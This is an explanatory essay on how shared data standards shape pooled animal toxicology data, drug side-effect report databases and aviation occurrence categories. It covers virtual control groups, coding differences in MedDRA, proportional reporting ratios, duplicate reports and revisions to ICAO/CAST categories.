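All of these searches used the FDA's collection. *Toxicology & Background Control Data Sharing Initiative*, a page by BioCelerate's parent organisation, TransCelerate, says that regulators tend to have a better view of the data than any single company. In response, BioCelerate had its members build their own collection.

The members use the DataCelerate platform, which TransCelerate's *What Is DataCelerate?* describes as open only to companies that belong to the two organisations. Toxicology data came first, in 2018, partly because the SEND format existed, according to Clinical Research News' *DataCelerate Harmonizes Data, Unifies Companies During Drug Development* (2018). Members choose what to contribute, and can upload SEND files or, for older studies, PDF reports. Automated tools on the platform remove identifying details from the structured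 files and harmonise the data.

BioCelerate had seven member companies by 2021. TransCelerate's *How Shionogi and Bristol Myers Squibb Leverage Data Sharing* (2021) described two uses of the database. Shionogi, a Japanese drug company, was working on a drug that acts on a particular enzyme. It searched the database by type of drug and found two studies of drugs that act on the same enzyme. Including Shionogi's own data, there were four studies, and all showed damage to the adrenal glands, which suggested that the drugs' effect on the enzyme was the cause. Bristol Myers Squibb compared six studies, including another company's, and found that the drugs damaged similar organs.

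Both comparisons were small, and both came from an organisation that wants more members. But neither company needed a precise rate, and one or two good studies can help with a comparison like this. Each company did need to know the other drug's target, which companies are reluctant to reveal.

The European project eTRANSAFE, which followed eTOX, shows how reluctant companies were to share their data. Its partners could donate studies in SEND format or have their laboratory systems' records converted to something close to it, and donations came in much faster than they had for eTOX. However, at the project's midpoint, Pognan and colleagues reported that 91% of the donated data could not be shared within the consortium. The companies had given the files to Lhasa, the neutral body that also held eTOX's data, but had not cleared them for the other partners to see. The common format had made donating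 easier but had not removed the legal obstacles to sharing.

Each company classified data with its own decision tree, and the results varied, but they broadly agreed that the most sensitive information was the drug's chemical structure, its target or the disease it was for, and sometimes a toxic effect that was rare or pointed to how the drug worked. The partners therefore explored a middle category, partial sharing, in which a company would share everything measured in the animals but withhold the structure, the compound's name and code, its target and intended use, the results of laboratory screens for unintended targets, and the company's own name.

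Pognan and colleagues list four uses for data in this form. Analysts can use the control groups to work out normal ranges. They can study how often findings occur and which species are most sensitive, since neither question requires the drug's chemical structure. Someone who comes across a rare finding can ask the data's owner for more details in confidence, presumably through Lhasa, because the company's name is hidden. And once a drug is no longer confidential, the company only has to change the status of data already in the database.

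Partial sharing would not have helped Shionogi much. Its search depended on knowing what the other company's drug was for.

Sharing data from control animals avoids most of these problems. These animals never received the drug, so their results don't reveal its structure or effects, and the eTRANSAFE companies agreed that they could share such data without restriction. Five of the companies started by pooling control data from four-week rat studies.

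### Five companies' control rats

The companies also wanted to use fewer live control animals, which make up about a quarter of the animals in a standard toxicity study. With enough records of past controls, a laboratory could replace some or all of its live controls with a virtual control group, a set of past animals chosen to resemble the treated animals. This works only if control rats from different companies are interchangeable.

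Kellner, Amberg and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective analysis of clinical laboratory parameters in Han Wistar rat controls*, examined data that Bayer, Merck KGaA, Novartis, Roche and Sanofi had pooled from 1,288 studies of one rat strain between 1988 and 2022. Although the companies had supplied the data in SEND or a similar format, the curators still had to reduce 821 names for laboratory tests to 136, and 125 units of measurement to 24. Of 780,205 blood measurements, 457,605 (59%) had a matching body weight and study year and were complete enough to use. A few values were plainly wrong. Seven creatinine readings from one company were between 24 and 38 millimoles per litre, while the next highest in the pool was 0.18. The researchers suspect misplaced units in cases like this.

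They then tested how much of the remaining variation depended on the rat's body weight (a stand-in for age), the study year and the company that supplied the data. Their measure, partial eta squared, is the variation linked to one factor divided by the sum of that variation and the variation that none of the factors explains. It runs from 0 to 1, and researchers conventionally call 0.14 or more a large effect. The company's value was 0.34 for potassium in female rats and 0.33 for glucose in males, but only about 0.01 for aspartate aminotransferase, a liver enzyme. The average across all 28 measurements was about 0.10 for the company and about 0.12 for the study year.

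Laboratory ownership doesn't itself affect a rat's potassium level, but the company's name is a proxy for factors the database doesn't capture, such as diet, staff and methods of analysis. An analyst who knows the name can at least correct for differences between companies, but partial sharing leaves it out. In the control pool, each record can still be traced to its study and test facility.

### The anaesthetic that SEND left out

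Researchers at Bayer found one of these hidden differences in their own company's data. In *Hurdles and signposts on the road to virtual control groups* (2023), Gurjanov, Kreuchwig and colleagues wanted to know whether virtual controls would reproduce the result of a real 2018 study, in which a drug had raised blood calcium in male rats. The ten control rats averaged 2.57 millimoles per litre, and the high-dose group averaged 2.69.

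The researchers used only past controls that were male rats of the same strain and similar age and had received the same vehicle by the same route. Bayer's laboratory in Wuppertal had made all the measurements. Of 114 studies, 30 qualified. But when the researchers plotted the calcium values, they saw two peaks instead of one. The average was 2.87 before 2017 and 2.55 afterwards.

The laboratory had switched the anaesthetic it used before drawing blood from carbon dioxide, which can raise calcium, to isoflurane, which lowers it. SEND files don't routinely record the anaesthetic, so the researchers had to look it up in each study's written report. The difference in calcium between the two anaesthetics, 0.32, was nearly three times the drug's effect at the highest dose.

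To see how this would affect a study's conclusions, they replaced the ten real controls with ten randomly chosen past ones and repeated the statistical test. They did this 500 times drawing from all the past controls, and another 500 times drawing only from those given isoflurane, as in the 2018 study.

| Dose group | Original result | Same result with both anaesthetics in the pool | Same result with isoflurane only |
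|---|---|---|---|
| Low | No significant change | 52% | 74% |
| Middle | Calcium raised | 2% | 97% |
| High | Calcium raised | 5% | 100% |

With both anaesthetics in the pool, the virtual controls averaged about as much calcium as the high-dose rats, so the drug's effect usually disappeared. In 15% of the middle-dose runs, the drug even appeared to lower calcium significantly.

This was one effect in one study, so the percentages don't show how often virtual controls fail. Filtering for isoflurane also lowered the match for body weight in the low-dose group from 94% to 76%, although the anaesthetic should not affect body weight. Nothing was wrong with the files. Even if every record had met the SEND standard, used the right terms and units, and come from one laboratory, the pool would still have given the wrong answer. Across several companies, there are more differences in procedure to find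 and fewer people who remember when a procedure changed.

### Replacing controls in 40 Roche studies

Duchateau-Nguyen and colleagues tested virtual controls on a larger scale. They re-analysed three liver enzymes in 40 Roche rat studies from 2002 to 2022, most of them two weeks long.

For each study, the researchers searched Roche's archive for control rats of the same sex and strain, dosed by the same route in the previous ten years. The rats' starting weights had to be within 5 grams of those of the treated animals, and their blood tests had to be within a week of the same study day. The researchers did not match rats by supplier, test facility or vehicle, partly because the archive's entries were incomplete. They also removed values outside the normal range, about 1.6% of the measurements used to set that range. From the remaining rats, they drew 1,000 groups of the same size as the original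 control group and kept the 100 that came from the widest mix of studies.

They then compared the treated rats with each virtual group. They measured the effect as the probability that a randomly chosen treated rat has a higher enzyme level than a randomly chosen control, so 0.5 means no effect. They counted a virtual group as agreeing with the original if its result fell inside the original's 95% confidence interval. There were 657 comparisons, one for each combination of enzyme, dose and sex in each study. They repeated the analysis with hybrid groups, which kept half of the original controls.

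| Share of the 657 comparisons | All controls virtual | Half of the controls virtual |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 groups agreed with the original | 46.9% | 76.7% |
| Some agreed | 50.5% | 23.1% |
| None agreed | 2.6% | 0.15% |

The researchers think virtual controls would rarely have changed a study's overall conclusion, but their test was fairly lenient. The original control groups had only 4 to 14 rats of each sex, so their confidence intervals were often wide enough to include many different results. When the researchers compared statistical significance instead, at least 90 of the 100 groups matched the original in 43.8% of comparisons, down from 68.5% by the first measure. The researchers acknowledge that the hybrid design did better largely because half of its controls were the original rats. No toxicologist reviewed the results, and the study didn't include microscopic findings.

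In all 17 comparisons in which no virtual group agreed, the original controls had unusually high or low enzyme levels compared with Roche's other studies. Nobody knows why. If the cause was something like the handling of the animals, it probably affected the treated rats too, and only controls kept in the same room at the same time would reveal that. A virtual group of typical rats would make the unusual levels look like an effect of the drug.

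### Where regulators have accepted virtual controls

In March 2026 the European Medicines Agency published a draft opinion on an application from five drug companies and a project management firm. EMA's *Draft Qualification opinion for Virtual Control Groups* (2026) accepts virtual controls in place of live ones only in the preliminary rat studies that companies run to choose doses for the main toxicity studies. A mistake at that stage matters less, because the main study still has its own controls. The companies had re-analysed eight rat studies, and in all of them virtual controls led to the same highest dose without harmful effects as live controls, although some individual findings disappeared and some new ones appeared.

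The agency assessed the method of choosing past animals but not the database itself. It had earlier asked the companies about important measurements missing from the database, according to EMA's *Initial Qualification Procedure List of Issues and Replies*. Comments on the draft opinion closed on 12 May 2026. VICT3R, the European project that has taken over the work from eTRANSAFE, still described the opinion as a draft in slides from that year. VICT3R was also preparing to apply to the FDA, according to CORDIS, the European Commission's research information service.

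The agency's acceptance depends on companies following VICT3R's *Standard Operating Procedure for the Implementation of Virtual Control Groups*. The procedure calls for past data in SEND format and lists the information each record needs, including the vehicle, the animal supplier and the test facility's location. Where no controlled terminology exists, as with the composition of a vehicle, a laboratory may use its own terms if it documents them. The anaesthetic is not on the list, but the procedure recommends plotting measurements over time, which is how the Bayer researchers noticed their problem.

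The procedure also advises choosing past controls from the same test facility as the new study. This is sensible because results vary so much between companies, but it removes much of the benefit of pooling with rivals. A company that tests in its own laboratory would draw its virtual controls from its own archive. Companies would gain from each other's control animals mainly when they had hired the same contract laboratory.

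## Drug side-effect reports: a shared form and a shared dictionary

Far more people take a drug once it is on sale than took part in its trials, so doctors start to see reactions that were too rare or too slow to appear during the trials. In the United States, doctors, pharmacists and patients can report a suspected reaction to the FDA or to the drug's manufacturer, which must pass it on. Both kinds of report go into one FDA database, long known as FAERS and now called the Adverse Event Monitoring System. It held 26.3 million reports at the end of 2025 (Panajotovikj and Mestres, 2026, *Global patterns and trends in spontaneous reporting systems*). Regulators and other national bodies in 160 countries contribute to VigiBase, the World Health Organization's database, which the Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden maintains. VigiBase held 44 million reports in January 2026.

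Drug makers can see much more of each other's side-effect data than of each other's animal study data. The FDA publishes the coded fields of side-effect reports, but not the written accounts of what happened, so any company can search for reactions to a competitor's drug.

### What makes a report valid

The common rules come from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), where drug regulators and industry associations agree on technical requirements. The ICH first agreed its guideline on side-effect reports in 2003 and adopted a revision in September 2025. The European version, EMA's *ICH E2D(R1) Guideline on post-approval safety data* (2025), came into effect on 18 March 2026. Each region applies the rules through its own law, and the duties fall on the company that holds the licence to sell the drug. Reporting is voluntary for doctors in the United States, but Swiss law requires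 them to report serious reactions and any that the drug's label doesn't mention.

A company can submit a case only if it has at least:

- one identifiable patient
- one identifiable reporter
- one suspect drug
- one adverse event or suspected reaction

"Identifiable" means only that the information is enough to show that the person exists. An age group or sex is enough for the patient, and the reporter can stay anonymous. "Twenty patients experienced nausea" does not count as a case until the company learns something about a particular patient. A social media username is also not enough.

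The guideline defines an adverse event as anything medically harmful that happens to a patient who has taken a drug, whatever the cause. An adverse reaction is an event that the drug may well have caused. If someone reports an event unprompted, the company must treat it as a suspected reaction even if the reporter says nothing about the cause. If the event came up because the company was already in contact with the patient, for instance through a nurse support programme, the company submits it only if the reporter or the company sees a reasonable possibility that the drug caused it. The basic case definition also varies by region, because some regions require reports of events and others only of reactions.

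An event is serious if it causes death, puts the patient at risk of death at the time, leads to or prolongs a hospital stay, causes lasting disability, or is a birth defect. Doctors and companies can also judge an event serious if it could have led to one of these outcomes without treatment. Companies must report reactions that are both serious and unexpected within 15 calendar days. "Unexpected" means that the local product label does not cover the reaction, so the 15-day deadline can apply to a reaction in one country but not in another.

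### The E2B message

Companies send each case as an electronic message in a format called E2B, which the ICH also developed. Like SEND, it has numbered or coded fields, but it describes one patient's case instead of a whole study. The table shows part of a message about an imaginary patient.

| Field | What it holds | Value |
|---|---|---|
| C.2.r.3 | The reporter's country | GB |
| D.2.2 | The patient's age when the reaction began | 67 years |
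| D.5 | The patient's sex | Male |
| E.i.1.1a | The reaction in the reporter's own words | Inflamed lungs after third infusion |
| E.i.2.1b | The dictionary code for the reaction | The code for "Pneumonitis" |
| E.i.4 | The date the reaction began | 4 May 2026 |
| G.k.1 | The drug's role | Suspect |

The message also has a free-text narrative, which should describe the whole medical case in chronological order. As in eTOX, the original wording stays in the record beside the standard term.

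Since 1 October 2026, the FDA has required companies to use the latest version, E2B(R3), when they send reports on marketed drugs from their own databases. A company without the necessary software can type its reports into a web form.

### The MedDRA dictionary

The code for the reaction comes from the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities (MedDRA), which the ICH developed. Its terms form five levels. The counts below are for version 26.1 and come from *Adverse events affecting recovery from seasonal influenza vaccination in the hypertensive population*.

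| Level | Number of terms | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest level term | 87,592 | Joint pain |
| Preferred term | 26,180 | Arthralgia |
| High level term | 1,855 | Joint related signs and symptoms |
| High level group term | 354 | Joint disorders |
| System organ class | 27 | Musculoskeletal and connective tissue disorders |

A coder picks the lowest level term closest to the reporter's words. Each lowest level term belongs to only one preferred term, so the choice also determines the preferred term, which is the level that analysts usually count. Manufacturers code the reports they submit to the FDA, and FDA staff code those that doctors and patients send in directly.

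Reports can be pooled without MedDRA. VigiBase has collected them since 1968, and until the mid-2000s it used an older and coarser WHO dictionary. MedDRA is also used outside side-effect reports. Pognan and colleagues describe how the eTRANSAFE partners mapped SEND's terms for animal findings to MedDRA so that they could compare animals with patients.

### Finding a pattern without knowing who took the drug

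None of these databases records how many people took each drug, so an analyst has no measure of exposure and cannot calculate how often a reaction occurs. What the analyst can do is check whether a reaction makes up an unusually large share of the reports on one drug. The usual measure is the proportional reporting ratio:

PRR = (a / m) ÷ (c / n)

Here m is the number of reports on the drug, and a is the number of those that list the reaction. For all other drugs, n is the number of reports and c is the number that list the reaction. If 20 of 1,000 reports on a drug list a reaction and 200 of 100,000 reports on other drugs do, the shares are 2% and 0.2%, so the ratio is 10.

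Now suppose that coders put half of the drug's 20 cases under a neighbouring dictionary term.

| How coders handle the reaction | Reports on the drug | Reports on other drugs | PRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| One term for every case | 20 of 1,000 | 200 of 100,000 | 10 |
| Half of this drug's cases under a neighbouring term | 10 of 1,000 | 200 of 100,000 | 5 |
| Half of every drug's cases under a neighbouring term | 10 of 1,000 | 100 of 100,000 | 10 |

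The ratio falls to 5 in the second row because this drug's coders classify cases differently from everyone else's. In the third row, all coders split the cases the same way, so the ratio is unchanged.

Analysts usually apply a threshold to decide which ratios deserve attention. Panajotovikj and Mestres flag a drug and a reaction if at least five reports name both and the lower limit of the ratio's 95% confidence interval is above 1. The interval is about 6.3 to 15.8 for the ratio of 10 and 2.7 to 9.4 for the ratio of 5, so this drug would be flagged either way. A less widely used drug could be missed. If 8 of its 400 reports named the reaction, its ratio would also be 10, but splitting the cases would leave only four under the original term, too few to flag.

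### One lung reaction under several names

In practice, coders do split similar cases between different terms. Freppel, Benis and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of interstitial lung disease in pharmacovigilance databases*, studied VigiBase reports of a group of conditions that inflame or scar the lungs. The broad version of MedDRA's ready-made search for these conditions covers 83 preferred terms. For the cancer drug nivolumab, 36% of the terms in the reports were "interstitial lung disease" and 42% were "pneumonitis". An analyst who searched only for "interstitial lung disease" would miss most of the cases.

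The choice of term also differed by country. Reports from France and Japan mostly used "interstitial lung disease", while "pneumonitis" was more common in reports from the United States and Germany. A 2005 study had found similar differences between countries under the old WHO dictionary. If two rival drugs harmed the lungs equally often but one sold mainly in Japan and the other mainly in the United States, a search for either term alone would make one drug look more harmful.

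The broad search solves this problem but adds vaguer terms, such as "lung infiltration", that can describe other illnesses. Analysts should therefore run the analysis both ways, but few do. Freppel and colleagues reviewed 22 published studies of drugs and lung disease that used such databases. Half relied on individual preferred terms, and only six checked whether a different analysis changed their results.

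Coders seem to disagree less when they start from the same words. *Challenges in Coding Adverse Events in Clinical Trials*, a 2012 review, found only one study that compared two coders, who chose different preferred terms for 12% of events. In *Validating a Framework for Coding Patient-Reported Health Information* (2018), expert reviewers considered the codes appropriate for 97% of 3,234 descriptions that patients wrote. That is a looser test than agreement, since two different codes can both be appropriate. The larger differences between countries may therefore begin before coding, when doctors choose different names for the same illness.

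### One patient, several reports

The same case can enter a database more than once. A patient and a doctor may both report it, or a doctor may tell both the FDA and the manufacturer. If a medical journal describes a patient who fell ill on a drug that several companies sell, each company may submit the case. Some companies must also monitor the European database, EudraVigilance, where they come across their competitors' reports. They may then have to send these reports to the FDA, which may already have them.

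In *An Evaluation of Duplicate Adverse Event Reports Characteristics*, Janiczak, Tanveer and colleagues (2025) checked 2,297 reports that FDA staff had gathered for 12 safety reviews. Of these, 901 (39%) described a case that appeared more than once. They covered only 237 cases, one of which appeared 21 times. The proportion ranged from 0% to 94% across the 12 reviews. It is probably lower in the database as a whole, because reviews of a single drug and reaction tend to bring copies together.

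The copies often disagreed. Every copy listed the same preferred terms in only 29% of the 237 cases, and in only 16% the copies matched on all seven items that the researchers compared, including age, sex and suspect drugs. Of the 222 cases coded as serious, 94 had copies that listed different serious outcomes, such as a hospital stay in one and both a hospital stay and a threat to life in another. Some of these differences probably reflect later information about the patient rather than unreliable coding, but they still make the copies hard to find.

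Duplicate reports can raise or lower the ratio. If ten of the 20 reports in the earlier example were repeats, the true ratio would be about 5. If half of the 200 reports on other drugs were repeats, the true ratio would be about 20, and the duplicates would have halved it.

Removing duplicates by computer reduces the problem but introduces errors. Panajotovikj and Mestres removed reports that matched on every field they compared, or that differed in only one small way. This cut the FDA's database from 26.3 million reports to 20.3 million and VigiBase from 42.4 million to 39.5 million. About 11.1 million of the remaining reports were in both databases, so adding the two together would count those twice. The method probably also missed many duplicates, because the FDA's known duplicates rarely agreed on every item.

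The Uppsala Monitoring Centre uses a more flexible method, which weighs matching details by how unusual they are. *A Scalable Predictive Modeling Approach to Duplicate Detection in Pharmacovigilance* (Barrett, Erlanson and colleagues, 2026) compares a new version with the one in routine use. For drug reports, 54% of the pairs the new version flagged were real duplicates, compared with 41% for the old one. The new version found 40% to 86% of the known duplicates in different test sets, while the old one found 24% to 53%.

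The old version did especially badly on countries with unusual patterns of drug use. In one African country it would have cut 19,042 reports to 13,363. A doctor checked 15 of the suspected pairs there, and none was a real duplicate. The new version would have left 18,756 reports.

Privacy makes duplicates harder to find. VigiBase no longer includes patients' initials, which the old version had used for matching. National centres have confirmed some duplicates that even a person could not recognise from the information left in VigiBase. A single worldwide number for each case would help, but none exists. E2B has a field for the number a case had in an earlier transmission, but Barrett and colleagues could link only about 65,000 pairs of reports this way.

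### Reactions that nobody reports

Most reactions never reach a database. Weber, Bartel and colleagues (2026), in *Increasing the reporting of adverse drug reaction‐related hospitalizations*, studied four Swiss hospitals, which had sent the regulator an average of 18 reports a year between 2018 and 2022. They searched the hospitals' diagnosis codes for admissions that a drug had probably caused, then confirmed each one from the patient's records. They reported 200 cases from the second half of 2023 and estimated that the hospitals have about 500 a year. The earlier reports therefore covered less than 4% of these cases, although Swiss law requires doctors to report every one. Once the researchers had confirmed a case, compiling and sending the report took a median of eight minutes.

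Three further cases were not valid reports because the records said too little about the drug. One patient had taken an unspecified "Ayurvedic medication".

Even heavy under-reporting does not change the proportional reporting ratio if it is uniform. If doctors reported only 4% of all reactions to every drug, a and m would shrink by the same factor, as would c and n. But reporting is not uniform. If news coverage led doctors to report the reaction in the example twice as often for that one drug, 40 of its 1,020 reports would name it, and the ratio would rise from 10 to almost 20 without any change in the drug's effects.

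The ratio also depends on what else is in the database. *Glucocorticoid-centered drug spectrum of non-jaw osteonecrosis* (2026) examined reports of bone death in patients taking glucocorticoids, a class of anti-inflammatory drugs. A similar measure, the reporting odds ratio, was 54.4 in Japan's database and 10.3 in Canada's. The study attributes the gap to differences in the databases' other reports, not to differences between patients.

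A high ratio therefore gives a regulator reason to read the individual reports and look for other evidence, and it can reveal a rare reaction that no single company or country would have noticed. It cannot show how common the reaction is. If doctors reported 4% of cases, the 20 reports in the example would represent 500 patients, which would be 5% of users if 10,000 people had taken the drug and 0.05% if a million had. The ratio would be 10 in both cases. A company also cannot conclude that its drug, with a ratio of 5, is safer than a rival's with a ratio of 10. It would need to know how many people took each drug and what share of the reactions doctors reported, and an E2B message contains neither figure.

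## Aircraft accidents and incidents: the ICAO categories

Airlines and aviation authorities count flights, so they have the measure of exposure that side-effect databases lack. But two countries' accident rates are comparable only if both define "accident" the same way. ICAO defines the word in Annex 13, on accident investigation, to the Convention on International Civil Aviation.

### Accidents, serious incidents and incidents

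Under Annex 13, an accident happens between the time someone boards an aircraft intending to fly and the time everyone has got off, and it has one of three outcomes. The first is a death or serious injury from being in the aircraft, from direct contact with any part of it or from jet blast, according to *Occurrence Class Taxonomy*, a page from the aviation safety site SKYbrary. The second is damage that affects the aircraft's strength or the way it flies and would normally need major repair. The third is that the aircraft is missing or nobody can reach it.

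A serious incident is one that nearly became an accident. An incident is any other event that affects, or could affect, the safety of a flight. Aviation authorities call all these events "occurrences".

Countries have not always kept to this wording. Until the end of 2022, Australia also counted an occurrence as an accident if it destroyed or seriously damaged any property, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Occurrence category taxonomy and terminology*. If a taxiing aircraft wrecked a parked truck and suffered only a dented wing tip, that counted as an accident in 2022. Under the definition Australia adopted in January 2023, it would count only if someone was badly hurt.

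Serious incidents are harder to distinguish from ordinary ones, because the distinction depends on what might have happened. ICAO found that states struggled with this distinction, so in 2020 it added a flow chart to Annex 13 to help them, as its *Updates on Annex 13 and Doc 9756 Amendments* (2021) explains.

### ICAO's reporting system

States report accidents and serious incidents to ICAO through its Accident/Incident Data Reporting system, ADREP. ICAO describes the system's taxonomy as a set of definitions and descriptions for gathering and reporting this data. The taxonomy includes lists of permitted values for aircraft type, phase of flight, damage, injury level and kind of occurrence. ICAO was updating the taxonomy as of late 2026.

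In practice, states often leave the reporting to others. In October 2021, ICAO's office for Asia and the Pacific told the region's accident investigators that direct reports from states had been very rare. Most of the data on incidents and serious incidents came from manufacturers, international organisations, the news and social media. The office attributed this to the time states took to decide whether an incident was serious.

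Each year, ICAO has a group of experts review how the previous year's accidents involving aeroplanes over 5,700 kg were classified. The group has about 17 members from states and regional bodies, eight from international organisations and eight from large manufacturers, including Boeing and Airbus, as well as ICAO staff.

A single group that checks every record can correct differences between states' coding, whereas drug companies each code their own side-effect reports. This only works for small numbers of records, so one group can review all the world's accidents to large aeroplanes but not the hundreds of thousands of lesser incidents.

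### Target definitions

The list of occurrence categories comes from a joint team of ICAO and the US Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), a partnership of government and industry. CAST was formed in 1997, after airlines and manufacturers had already formed their own safety coalition. *A Stellar CAST* (Matthews, 2007) recounts that in February 1997 a White House commission set a goal of cutting the fatal accident rate by 80% within ten years.

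CAST and ICAO set up the joint team in 1999 to remove obstacles to analysing and sharing safety data, according to SKYbrary's *CAST/ICAO Common Taxonomy Team (CICTT)*. Organisations lacked standard terms for events, and existing lists often had no category for hazards from new technology.

The team includes experts from airlines, aircraft and engine manufacturers, pilots' associations, regulators and accident investigation bodies. They come from the United States, Canada, Japan, the European Union and four individual European countries. One person from ICAO and one from CAST co-chair it. Besides the occurrence categories, the team has written standard groupings for aircraft models, engines and phases of flight, so that two airlines flying the same aircraft can record it under the same name.

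In ICAO's *Aviation Occurrence Categories* (2017), the team says it does not expect governments and companies to change their existing systems or definitions immediately, and offers "target" definitions for them to adopt when they plan new systems. This probably made agreement easier. An airline that is already replacing its software can adopt new categories at little extra cost, but one that changes categories at another time has to retrain its staff and either convert its old records or accept a break in its statistics. The team also had no power like the FDA's to reject submissions in the wrong format.

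The drawback is that organisations can keep their own lists indefinitely. Australia's investigators still use a three-level taxonomy modelled on a version of ADREP from 2000. They include a category only if people report it often or it is rare but important, because they believe a simple scheme produces better data. The table compares some of their categories with the joint team's.

| Event | Joint team's category | Australian category |
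|---|---|---|
| A passenger falls ill | Medical | Cabin injuries, which also covers illness |
| The crew lose control in the air | Loss of control–inflight | Loss of control |
| The crew lose control on the ground | Loss of control–ground | Loss of control |
| The aircraft runs out of fuel | Fuel related | Exhaustion |
| Water gets into the fuel | Fuel related | Contamination |

An analyst can combine Australia's fuel categories to match the joint team's single one, but would have to read the reports to split the joint team's category. Australia has a single category for loss of control where the joint team has separate ones, but it also records the phase of flight, which shows whether the aircraft was in the air. For passenger illness, the analyst has to separate the sick from the injured case by case.

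### How a category works

The joint team's list has 36 categories. Each has a short code, a definition, and usage notes on what the category includes and excludes.

The code CFIT stands for "controlled flight into or toward terrain". A typical case is a crew who fly a working aircraft into a mountain that they cannot see. The definition covers a collision or near collision in flight with terrain, water or an obstacle "without indication of loss of control". The usage notes then send similar events elsewhere:

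| What happened | Category to use instead |
|---|---|
| The crew lost control before the impact | Loss of control–inflight (LOC–I) |
| The crew were flying low on purpose, for example to spray crops | Low altitude operations (LALT) |
| The aircraft hit an obstacle during take-off or landing | Collision with obstacles during takeoff and landing (CTOL) |
| The aircraft touched down short of the runway | Undershoot/overshoot (USOS) |
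| A pilot crashed the aircraft deliberately | Security related (SEC) |

Exclusions like these matter because aircraft hit the ground in many accidents. Without them, one coder might file a crop duster's crash under CFIT and another under low altitude operations, and both would have followed the definitions.

A category describes the kind of event, not how bad it was. The category for controlled flight into terrain, CFIT, includes near collisions with terrain, and the category for mid-air collisions, MAC, includes genuine alerts from the equipment that warns pilots about nearby aircraft. If one airline has 50 MAC events and another has 5, the first may just record more alerts. Analysts therefore need both the category and the Annex 13 class, which records severity.

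An occurrence can have several codes. The team allowed this because the list is meant to prevent accidents, so every relevant part of an event should be on record. F–POST, the category for fire after an impact, must be used with at least one other code.

Because an event can have several codes, the category totals add up to more than the number of events. Anyone who wants a chart that adds up to 100% has to choose one code for each accident. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *"Priority" Occurrence Category by CAST/ICAO Common Taxonomy Team* (2023) does this for 94 fatal accidents from 2014 to 2018, and the two largest categories account for 44% of them. However, the joint team's definitions do not rank the categories, so two analysts with identical records could choose different codes and produce different charts.

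### An engine failure followed by loss of control

The joint team uses an engine failure to explain multiple coding. In the introduction to its list, it tells coders to record both events if an engine fails and the crew then lose control. Under the detailed category notes, however, the coder should add LOC–I only if the crew could still have controlled the aircraft. If the failure itself made the aircraft uncontrollable, the coder should record only the engine failure, under the code SCF–PP (system/component failure, powerplant).

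| What happened | Codes |
|---|---|
| An engine fails and the crew land safely | SCF–PP |
| An engine fails, the aircraft is still controllable, but the crew let it stall | SCF–PP and LOC–I |
| An engine fails in a way that makes the aircraft uncontrollable | SCF–PP |
| The engines stop because the tanks are empty, and the crew let the aircraft stall | FUEL and LOC–I |
| An engine fails, the crew let the aircraft stall, and a fire after the crash worsens the outcome | SCF–PP, LOC–I and F–POST |

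The condition makes sense for prevention, because better pilot training might have saved the aircraft in the second row but not the one in the third. But the coder has to judge, sometimes from wreckage, whether the crew could have kept control.

Suppose two countries each have 20 accidents in which control was lost after an engine failure. Investigators decide that 5 of the aircraft were uncontrollable in one country and 10 in the other. Both countries report 20 engine failures, but the first reports 15 losses of control and the second 10, because the uncontrollable aircraft are excluded. A coder who had read only the introduction would report 20 losses of control. A shared definition can't prevent such disagreements, though tests of coding reliability can measure how often they occur.

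The difference could affect priorities. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) ranked loss of control in flight as the top risk area for commercial aeroplanes in its review of 2014, followed by system or component failure, according to *EASA Annual Safety Review 2014 Published*, a summary by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance. Every engine failure that a coder judges uncontrollable counts only as component failure.

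### What happens to old records when the categories change

The joint team has revised its list several times. Each revision made the list more useful, but most also moved some events from one category to another.

| Date | Change | Effect on comparisons with older records |
|---|---|---|
| October 2008 | A category for birds | Earlier bird strikes are under "other" |
| April 2013 | A category for wildlife other than birds | Some animal collisions were previously under birds, ground collisions or runway incursions |
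| October 2013 | Categories for medical events and navigation errors | Most earlier medical emergencies are under cabin safety |
| December 2017 | Fuel category extended to exhausted batteries | Earlier cases in electric aircraft and drones may be elsewhere |

Before October 2013, coders recorded a medical emergency under cabin safety unless it involved a crew member or a patient on a medical evacuation flight. Now they record all medical emergencies as medical. Suppose an airline had recorded 300 cabin safety events a year, 200 of them for passengers who fell ill. In 2014 it would have recorded 100, an apparent improvement of two-thirds, even if nothing on board had changed.

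The airline can repair the series by recoding the illnesses in its old records. The joint team suggests doing this for bird strikes, replacing "other" with the bird code where the event involved a bird. Recoding is fairly easy if the airline kept a written description of each event, as eTOX kept the pathologists' original words, but impossible if it kept only yearly totals by category. When airlines pool their data, one may have recoded its history while another has not, and the combined trend then mixes two definitions.

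Organisations adopt new versions of the categories at different times. Version 4.7, from December 2017, appears to be the latest, but in January 2025 the US National Transportation Safety Board's data site still had version 4.6, *Aviation Occurrence Categories* (2013). The two versions differ little for airliners. The changes mainly concern rotorcraft and battery-powered aircraft, so the mismatch would affect comparisons of drone accidents most.

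Some events are still classified as "other" after new categories are added. The *Annual Safety Review 2016* from Luxembourg's civil aviation authority, the DAC, lists both "other" and "unknown" among the country's 12 most frequent categories that year. If a future revision creates a category for some of those events, analysts will have to search the old records again.

### Europe's law and its shared database

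European authorities began to pool their occurrence reports before the law required a common taxonomy. The European Commission first released its software for this, ECCAIRS (European Co-ordination Centre for Accident and Incident Reporting Systems), in 1998. A 2003 directive then required every member state to collect and share reports of certain incidents.

The states did this in different ways and ended up with several databases. The European Commission's *Evaluation of Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2021) describes two further problems. The directive required states to remove identifying details, which left authorities without crucial information. Some states also withheld reports because they feared that others would use the data to compare safety records for commercial purposes.

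The European Central Repository, a shared database, grew quickly. EASA's *Annual Safety Review 2014* says that states added an average of 6.6 reports a day in 2003 and 407 in 2012. EASA argued that European aviation had become so safe that no single country had enough data to learn the details it needed.

*Regulation (EU) No 376/2014 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014) replaced the directive in November 2015. It requires occurrence databases to use standard formats compatible with ECCAIRS and the ADREP taxonomy, and it lists the information every report must contain. Airlines, manufacturers and other organisations must report the listed types of occurrence, normally within 72 hours. National authorities must pass reports to the central repository within 30 days of entering them in their own databases.

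Compatible data can vary in detail. ECCAIRS's *Event phases* (2010) listed flight phases at five levels of detail, and a coder could stop at any of them. If one state records only that an aircraft was standing and another also records whether its engines were running, an analyst can still compare the records at the coarser level.

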